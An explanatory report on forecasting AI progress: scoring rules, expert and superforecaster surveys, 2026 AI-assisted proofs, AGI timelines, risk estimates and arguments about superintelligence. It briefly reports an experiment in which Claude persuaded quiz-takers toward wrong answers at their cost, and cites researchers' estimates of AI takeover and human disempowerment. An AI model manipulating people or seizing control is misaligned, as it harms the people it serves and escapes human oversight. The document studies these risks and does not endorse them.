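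The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk deserved more trust, but it found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The study had only 38 questions, so it could easily have missed a weak relationship. For now, a government can't settle a disagreement about the long-run dangers of AI by checking which side's short-run forecasts were more accurate.

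### Scoring a probability

Forecasting tournaments commonly use a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, its simplest form is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

For the olympiad result, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.835. If no AI had reached the gold standard by then, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007. The experts gave the event almost four times the probability but scored only slightly better, because the Brier score differs little between small probabilities when the event happens.

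Forecasters do best under this rule by stating the probability they actually believe. If an event's true probability is q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster who exaggerates or hedges can expect a worse score. The second term remains even for a perfect forecaster. A single bad score therefore proves little, since events with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 cases. Scores are more informative when averaged over many questions, preferably ones whose answers do not all depend on the same thing.

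The rule also needs an undisputed value for o. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions are much better defined than the situations people face elsewhere. Even a question about mathematics can be less well defined than it looks.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved one of them by 2025, when the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another. LEAP is the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations.

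In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median forecast was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters gave much the same figures. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians might solve one of the problems within a year or 18 months. One sceptic cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of the problems. Many sceptics thought that the problems needed deep new concepts and that language models could only recombine known techniques.

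On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, by developing a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found the proof using a model the company had not released. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, confirmed the proof. Hassabis's predicted date was off by about two months, though he had expected his own company to solve the problem.

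Ten weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Lean proof is 17.4 million lines long, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library verified the proof within days.

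Almost nobody had expected a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis to be announced in 2026. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that only days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers' forecasts, was 2035. A month earlier Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, had suggested 2050. Forecasters had had some warning, because on 6 October OpenAI had announced solutions to 722 open problems, including a weaker version of the hypothesis. The Metaculus estimate was in the 2040s in July and had since moved earlier, but not nearly far enough. Mowshowitz adds that many Metaculus users rarely update their forecasts, so an up-to-date estimate would probably have been somewhat earlier than 2035.

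The proof then drew a rush of attention to another Millennium Problem, P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within about a week, the probability on a real-money prediction market that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thought the new price was too high and the old one too low. Since one piece of news raised the probability tenfold, the original estimate must have rested on little evidence.

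The implications of these misses for ASI are debatable. Häggström thinks mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, so he takes the proof as a warning that recursive self-improvement may be close. One reply is that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than people thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares's answer that finding much better AI algorithms may then also be easier than people think. But a computer can check a proof, so neither result is much evidence about how soon AI will excel at work that can't be checked automatically.

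### Solved, but not officially

LEAP's question is still open because the forecasters were predicting a decision by the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allows an award only if a suitable journal has published the solution, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. A committee that includes at least two experts on the problem must then examine the solution. The only prize awarded so far came more than seven years after the solution was published.

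To count by the end of 2030, an AI solution must appear in a suitable journal by the end of 2028, and the institute must then decide fairly quickly. It has shown no wish to hurry. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but stands by the principle that acceptance should come from understanding. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will take years to reconstruct the ideas in the proof. The experts' 20% forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.64 if the institute recognises a solution in time and 0.04 if it doesn't, even though AI will have solved the same problems on the same dates in both cases.

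Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, took the rules into account. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that a prize by 2027 would have required someone to propose a solution by the end of 2025, so he gave it a 2% chance. He gave 40% for 2030, largely because of Hassabis's remark. The median expert gave 10% for 2027, which is hard to justify under the two-year rule. Many panelists were probably forecasting when AI would solve a problem, while others were forecasting when the institute would recognize a solution, and the median combines the two. Separate questions about a computer-checked proof, publication and the prize would have avoided this.

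Small changes in wording produced very different forecasts on Metaculus as well. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* counts a solution by anyone, and its forecast was 58% in January 2025. isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) sets no deadline within the next decade or so, and its forecast was 38% in November 2025. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires that the AI work alone and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. Only 17 people had answered by June 2026, and their median was December 2035. Even publication of the Riemann proof might not settle that question, because Alpöge guided Claude towards the proof.

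LEAP's own report also had a wording problem. LEAP had asked panelists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the text after readers objected, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The two figures can differ a good deal, since someone who feels sure that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

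### Two forecasts from the spring of 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters what the best AI's time horizon would be at the end of the year, at an 80% success rate. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

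The forecast rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. That was roughly METR's long-run rate, but growth had already sped up. With the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo had adopted that April, the forecast would have been 6.4 hours. The experts also gave even odds that a model would reach 8 hours by 2030. That date looks far too late, because going from 3.1 to 8 hours would take about five months if the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon in METR's November report. METR's estimates for the newest models are imprecise, but not by enough to change that conclusion.

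LEAP's next survey covered major risks from AI, including catastrophes and cybercrime. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

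The order did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models. Some panelists had expected an early restriction because they thought AI was already dangerous enough to provoke one, and the order suggests they were right about how soon a government would act. Others had argued that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its release, and the order fits that too. The order is better evidence of whether governments are willing to restrain AI than the fact that the question stayed open. The institute said it would also watch whether government action over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 met the conditions.

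### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasts about self-driving cars, by contrast, were mostly too optimistic. In September 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but at the end of 2020 it had none carrying paying passengers. According to the estimate Murphy and colleagues gave their panel, driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024.

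LEAP's experts forecast that this share would reach 7.3% in 2027 and 20% in 2030. The share would have to triple every year from 0.27% to reach their 2027 figure. Mayland assumed that it would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He compared AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies still have to build the cars and get permission city by city after the technology works. This delay may also help explain why forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too pessimistic about benchmarks and too optimistic about hydrogen plants. The data for 2027 will show whether his forecast or the median expert's was closer.

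Company heads have also given dates for general intelligence. In March 2024 Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. At the end of 2025 the leading models still failed at many tasks that take a skilled person a working day. Murphy and colleagues found that leaders of the main AI companies expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but most experts in the study did not. The earliest of those dates will pass at the end of 2026, and models still fail at some skilled work, such as METR's task of designing an AI evaluation.

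These failures are famous partly because they are embarrassing, and nobody has scored a complete list of what company heads predicted. Hassabis was nearly right about the Millennium Problems when most experts were sceptical. He had a financial interest in being believed, as Musk and Zimmer did, and he knew things about his company's work that outsiders didn't. Mayland said that much of his own forecasting was deciding how seriously to take someone with both that interest and that knowledge.

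### Can AI forecasters see further?

AI systems now make forecasts, and the best are roughly as accurate as superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. Half of the comparison uses questions generated from statistics such as share prices and conflict records. The other half uses questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which more often concern unusual events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above superforecasters on the market questions.

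"Indistinguishable" means that the data do not show a difference, though one could exist. The superforecasters had last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. It planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

Parity with superforecasters means that forecasts of their quality could become cheap and quick, but not by itself that anyone can see further ahead. An AI could update thousands of forecasts every day, which might have kept the Metaculus estimate for the Riemann hypothesis more current. ForecastBench can only score questions that have been answered, however, and nobody can yet score a forecast for 2040. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy did not predict their long-run views, and there is no evidence that it does so for AI.

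An AI forecaster was also wrong about the Riemann hypothesis. According to Mowshowitz, the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked Claude for the probability of a proof within a 40-day window, and Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Metaculus users had given a 50% chance of a proof by 2035, which comes to about 0.6% for a 40-day window if spread evenly over the intervening years. Claude's answer gets a Brier score of 0.999, almost the worst possible. This was a single answer, and a system built for forecasting, like Cassi's, might have done better.

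Claude's biggest mistake was not considering that someone might already have found the proof. According to Alpöge's timeline, the work was finished on 16 November, four days before he announced it. During those days, some people at Anthropic knew of the proof while everyone else still saw it as a remote possibility. Outsiders are in the same position whenever an AI company reaches a result with an unreleased model and keeps it to itself, and in those cases earlier disclosure would help them more than better forecasting.

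## What experts expect, and why they disagree

Anyone planning decades ahead has to rely largely on what informed people believe. Recent surveys suggest most of them expect AGI this century. But the groups surveyed differ by nearly twenty years on when it will arrive, and they disagree far more about how dangerous it will be.

### When AGI might arrive

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. For this question, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave 80%. If this does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance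 by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Taken together, the experts' median views make AGI more likely than not only in the late 2050s. The 2050 date is earlier because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never recognises AGI this century. An expert who held exactly these median views would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

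The panel also forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or 10. That is hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, unless AI can matter as much as agriculture did without being AGI. Part of the difference may be statistical, because the 35% is an average while the 20% comes from medians, and a few very high answers raise an average more than a median.

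People who work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in that field, estimated the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving. Their median answer was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Their definition was harder to meet than LEAP's in one way, because AGI had to be able to take over more than 90% of all jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. Some respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone. But their forecasts were only about whether such machines could be built, while LEAP's definition also requires that someone sells them and that the panel recognises them.

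Selection probably explains more of the gap than the definitions do, because someone who expects AGI in 2080 is less likely to make a career of AI safety. One critic of the summit survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and had given them memos to read before polling them. An organiser replied that many attendees had thought about these questions long before the summit and their answers varied widely.

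In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in 2025, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is compatible with LEAP's 80%, since researchers have most of a century to find a different method.

All of these surveys came before METR's November finding that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects forecasters' reactions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain, and people who change their minds dramatically get more attention than people who don't, so these reactions can't replace a new survey. Still, LEAP's panel had already underestimated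 how fast time horizons would grow, and its dates for AGI may be too late for the same reason.

### How much depends on the question

The best evidence on how far to trust such dates comes from an older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which collected predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One random group was asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another random group was asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

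An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the gap must come almost entirely from differences between the questions. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found gaps of more than 60 years.

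Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but point to two differences between the questions. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had to predict the automation of truck drivers, surgeons and others, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest case first may well lead people to give a later date.

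A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Some respondents were given a probability and asked for a year, while others were given a year and asked for a probability. On the task question, the first group put even odds 17 years away and the second put them 34 years away.

A date from a survey like this can therefore be off by decades for reasons unrelated to AI, and the usual margin of error doesn't account for those reasons because it covers only the choice of respondents. Comparing answers to the same question over time is more informative. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became popular, the date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for occupations from 2164 to 2116. Since both dates moved earlier, researchers had probably come to expect faster progress. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks had moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations had moved 28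 years later.

LEAP's 2050 figure is also ambiguous, because the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI in two ways. Its main text uses the 90th percentile of professionals, but a footnote to the same results refers to "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's standard is higher, and a system might meet the lower one years earlier.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues reply that they paid participants, revealed little about the content beforehand, and found similar response rates in most groups. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, which counts against the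 idea that activists filled the sample. It also means most forecasts came from people who had not thought extensively about the question.

The 2023 survey is also one of the few with a question about something close to ASI. Respondents estimated how soon AI would be vastly better than people at all professions, assuming machines could already do every task better than people. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 60% within thirty. Respondents also thought it about equally likely that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly right or broadly wrong. The typical researcher thus expected the step from AGI to ASI to take decades, but saw a real chance that it would be quick.

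### How dangerous it might be

Estimates of the danger vary even more than dates, partly because each survey asks about a different outcome.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | The same | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad long-run result, such as extinction, if machines can do every task | 5% |
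| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

The safety leaders' figure is the highest, but it covers the broadest range of outcomes. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but still saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The safety leaders also worried about people using AI to seize power. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing this, while on average the group leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing AI from taking over by itself.

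Superforecasters gave the lowest figure for extinction, but they don't think AI is safe. LEAP respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The groups disagree mainly about whether harm could grow into a global catastrophe.

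Wording can affect these answers even more than it affects dates. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. When the question included example odds of other rare events, their answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers may be less affected because they are more used to numbers. But a median of 5% from people who rarely think about small probabilities might mean little more than "unlikely, but not impossible".

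In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Someone can therefore expect AI to turn out well and still support restraint. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

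Comparison with a 2023 survey provides only weak evidence that opinion has since shifted towards restraint. In that survey, 35% of researchers preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% something faster. But it asked which pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected every project equally. A researcher could prefer slower progress under that assumption and still oppose a slowdown that rivals might ignore.

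### What argument changes

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts spent months exchanging arguments about AI risk, and the organisers paid them to be persuasive as well as accurate. The gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% barely narrowed, which suggests that they did not disagree only because they had heard different arguments. The disagreement within the groups was even larger. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of individual estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%.

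The same institute tried again in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides together, but even the best candidates would have closed only a small part of the gap. The two sides were much closer on the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

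Two people can disagree about risk because they expect different capabilities, or because they expect the same capabilities to have different consequences. LEAP's scenarios help separate these. In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one, a fivefold difference. The forecasts of the two sides in the adversarial collaboration ended up more than 160-fold apart, so disagreement about the next few years of progress falls far short of explaining the whole gap. Disagreement about progress later in the century could explain more of it. The two sides nearly agreed about the risk over a thousand years, which suggests that the sceptics doubted how soon the danger would arrive more than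 whether it existed.

The safety leaders give a cleaner comparison because they largely agree about timing. Nearly three quarters expected AGI by 2035, but their estimates of existential risk ranged from 5% to 95%. The correlation between their expected AGI dates and their risk estimates was −0.25, so differences in dates account for only about 6% of the variance in risk estimates. With 59 people the correlation is imprecise, and it would probably be stronger in a group whose dates varied more. But within this group, most of the disagreement about risk must be about what happens once AGI exists.

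In explaining their forecasts, optimists and pessimists on LEAP's panel agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk, because policy and society get less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would alarm governments into acting before one killed a tenth of humanity.

### Technical facts or views of history

Fisher and Severini think that the debate about the future of AI depends less on technical facts than on beliefs about history and technological change. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think this change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is probable. Weak skeptics make their own long-range predictions, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can. Fisher and Severini argue that everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions that science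 cannot settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate.

Their first question matters less for policy than it may seem. LEAP and the 2023 survey both define advanced AI by what it can do. A machine that outperforms professionals would raise the same problems of control even if it lacked real intelligence, which the philosopher John Searle argued might depend on features of biology that no machine has. Whether such performance is technically possible is a separate question.

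On the second question, strong skeptics have had a reasonable position. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his 2024 analysis of AI's effects to ten years because he considered anything further ahead too uncertain. When Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, a ten-year limit was a way to avoid the debate about AGI. It no longer is, because the AI Futures Project's dates fall well within ten years, and even LEAP's more cautious experts give AGI a substantial chance within fifteen.

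Fisher and Severini's third question is the most open to evidence. They describe a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold up progress elsewhere. Skeptics can cite Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. To keep progress steady, the world's research effort therefore has to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5% a year. The number of human researchers can't grow that fast forever, but the number of AI researchers might. Whether it can is partly a technical question, and METR has begun to gather measurements on it. Its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic covers only one company, so bottlenecks in the wider economy could still limit AI's effects.

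Skeptics' curves also need evidence. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, argues that all growth under competition follows an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected adoption to level off at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet. An S-curve fitted halfway up depends heavily on a guess about where the top is, much as Kurzweil's curve depends on his choice of milestones.

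Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have more to prove, because they must defend an answer to all three questions, including the claim that progress will stay exponential. This is fair to Kurzweil, but someone who only expects AGI doesn't have to defend exponential progress. Progress only has to continue until AI matches skilled people, and steady progress could also get there, though more slowly.

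Forecasts of timing have shifted as new technical results have come out, which would be surprising if the dispute were mostly about views of history. Researchers' dates for automating all tasks moved 13 years closer in a single year, and the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. LEAP's panelists changed their answers less. In the nine months to spring 2026, superforecasters raised their average rating of AI's impact by 0.39 of a level on Silver's scale and experts by 0.20, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

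Estimates of catastrophe have changed less, and the thesis fits them better, although Fisher and Severini set aside the question of whether AI will help or harm. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood and said he was "mildly depressed" himself. Temperament may well play a part, but some of the disagreement is about things that people can study. For example, some of LEAP's optimists expect governments to act on early disasters. Whether governments will do so is a question about institutions, in which AI researchers have no special expertise. Fisher and Severini's call to bring historians and political theorists into the debate makes most sense for such questions.

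## Theoretical arguments about whether superintelligence can be built

Experts who give dates for AGI assume that a machine can match people, and those who forecast ASI also assume that intelligence far above human level is possible. Arguments for both assumptions usually start from the brain.

### Brains and physical limits

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues in three steps that human-level AI is possible. The brain is a machine, meaning that its parts interact according to laws. People will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. A working emulation would be a human-level AI. The mathematician Roger Penrose objects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but even if he is right, engineers might build a machine that uses the same processes. Someone who thinks a nonphysical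 mind does part of the brain's work can still reject the first two steps.

Even if it works, the argument from brain emulation only shows that machines could reach human-level intelligence. In a 2009 talk reported by The New Atlantis, Chalmers said that going further requires an "extendible method", one that people can keep improving, and that brain emulation doesn't qualify. Emulations could run faster than brains, but he doesn't count speed alone as intelligence.

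Physics seems to leave room for machines that compute far more than a brain. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough at Landauer's limit for nearly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Nobody knows how much computing the brain does. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would probably be enough to match it, with a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Even at the top of that range, 20 watts would allow about 67,000 erasures per operation, more than a digital circuit needs for simple arithmetic. A machine can also be larger than a brain and use more power; a 100-megawatt data centre draws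 as much as five million brains.

These figures only describe computing power, and the argument leaves out how to turn that into intelligence. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, but nobody can make a single H100 do everything a person can. The chip has far less memory than the brain appears to have, but much of what is missing is software.

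Extra computing power may also improve ability less than one would hope. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvement in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. This is partly due to the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a player whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially when measured by those odds.

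### Tasks with a ceiling

Intelligence beyond the human level may not help much on some tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that chance plays such a large part in some outcomes that trained people already perform about as well as possible. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

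The forecasting prediction has held up so far. By July 2026 the best AI systems roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, as one would expect if people were already near the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. But AI would also match superforecasters at some point if it were going to far surpass them, so later scores will be more informative.

A 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues provides some evidence against the prediction about persuasion. People answered quiz questions for money while either another person or Anthropic's Claude tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude succeeded more often than human persuaders who were paid for success, even when it argued for wrong answers and so cost its listeners money. However, the human persuaders were not trained professionals, and losing a small quiz bonus is much less than a serious sacrifice.

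The argument never applied to mathematics, which has no such element of chance, so AI's 2026 proofs don't refute it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting and persuasion, an ASI might be no better than the best people at either. It could still be far better than people at science and programming, and would raise most of the same control problems.

### A proof that learning human-like cognition is intractable

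Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, but claim to prove that creating it in a machine is intractable. This means roughly that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could handle large cases. In their view, any AI developers build in the near future is at best a "decoy".

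The proof concerns a hypothetical engineer who can collect examples of situations and of how people behave in them. The engineer must use these examples to find a program, no longer than a fixed length, that picks a suitable response at least slightly more often than random guessing would.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a fast learning method of this kind would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, one receives sample inputs, each paired with a 0 or a 1, and a promise that either some short program predicts the digit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to find out which is true. With a fast learning method, one could train a program on the samples and check whether it predicted better than chance. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable on standard assumptions, so they conclude that the fast learning method can't exist.

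Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. A method for learning human behaviour only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including the output of an encryption program. A method could therefore succeed on human behaviour and fail on Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would show that no computer can learn to tell dark images from light ones, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks have been able to classify since 2012.

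The objection succeeds because, without the missing step, the proof shows only that no method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew in the 1980s. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is tractable, and the proof may be repairable. A repaired version would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and allow for learning methods that happen to suit that behaviour, as some neural networks suit images. It would still apply only to learning from examples of what people do. Developers also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, where a model can find solutions that no person has shown it.

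### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers also reconstructed Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In his terms, AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than any human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
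3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every step of Chalmers's argument depends on nothing stopping intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples of what might stop them are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. The treaty Miotti wants would be active prevention, so one can accept the whole argument and still think people could avoid building ASI.

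The emulation argument supports the first premise. The second is plausible if developers reach human-level intelligence by an extendible method, because improving the method further would take them past that level. The third depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% better at design than the last, the fiftieth will be 117 times as good as the original. But if each gain is half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total improvement will never reach 22%.

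For evidence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He calls the difference in their design abilities relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. The comparison also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

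Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and Moore's law continued only because the industry spent much more on research. He thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, since it lies in the problems themselves, whoever works on them. He also warns against extrapolating rapid growth. A 1960 model fitted past world population well but predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026.

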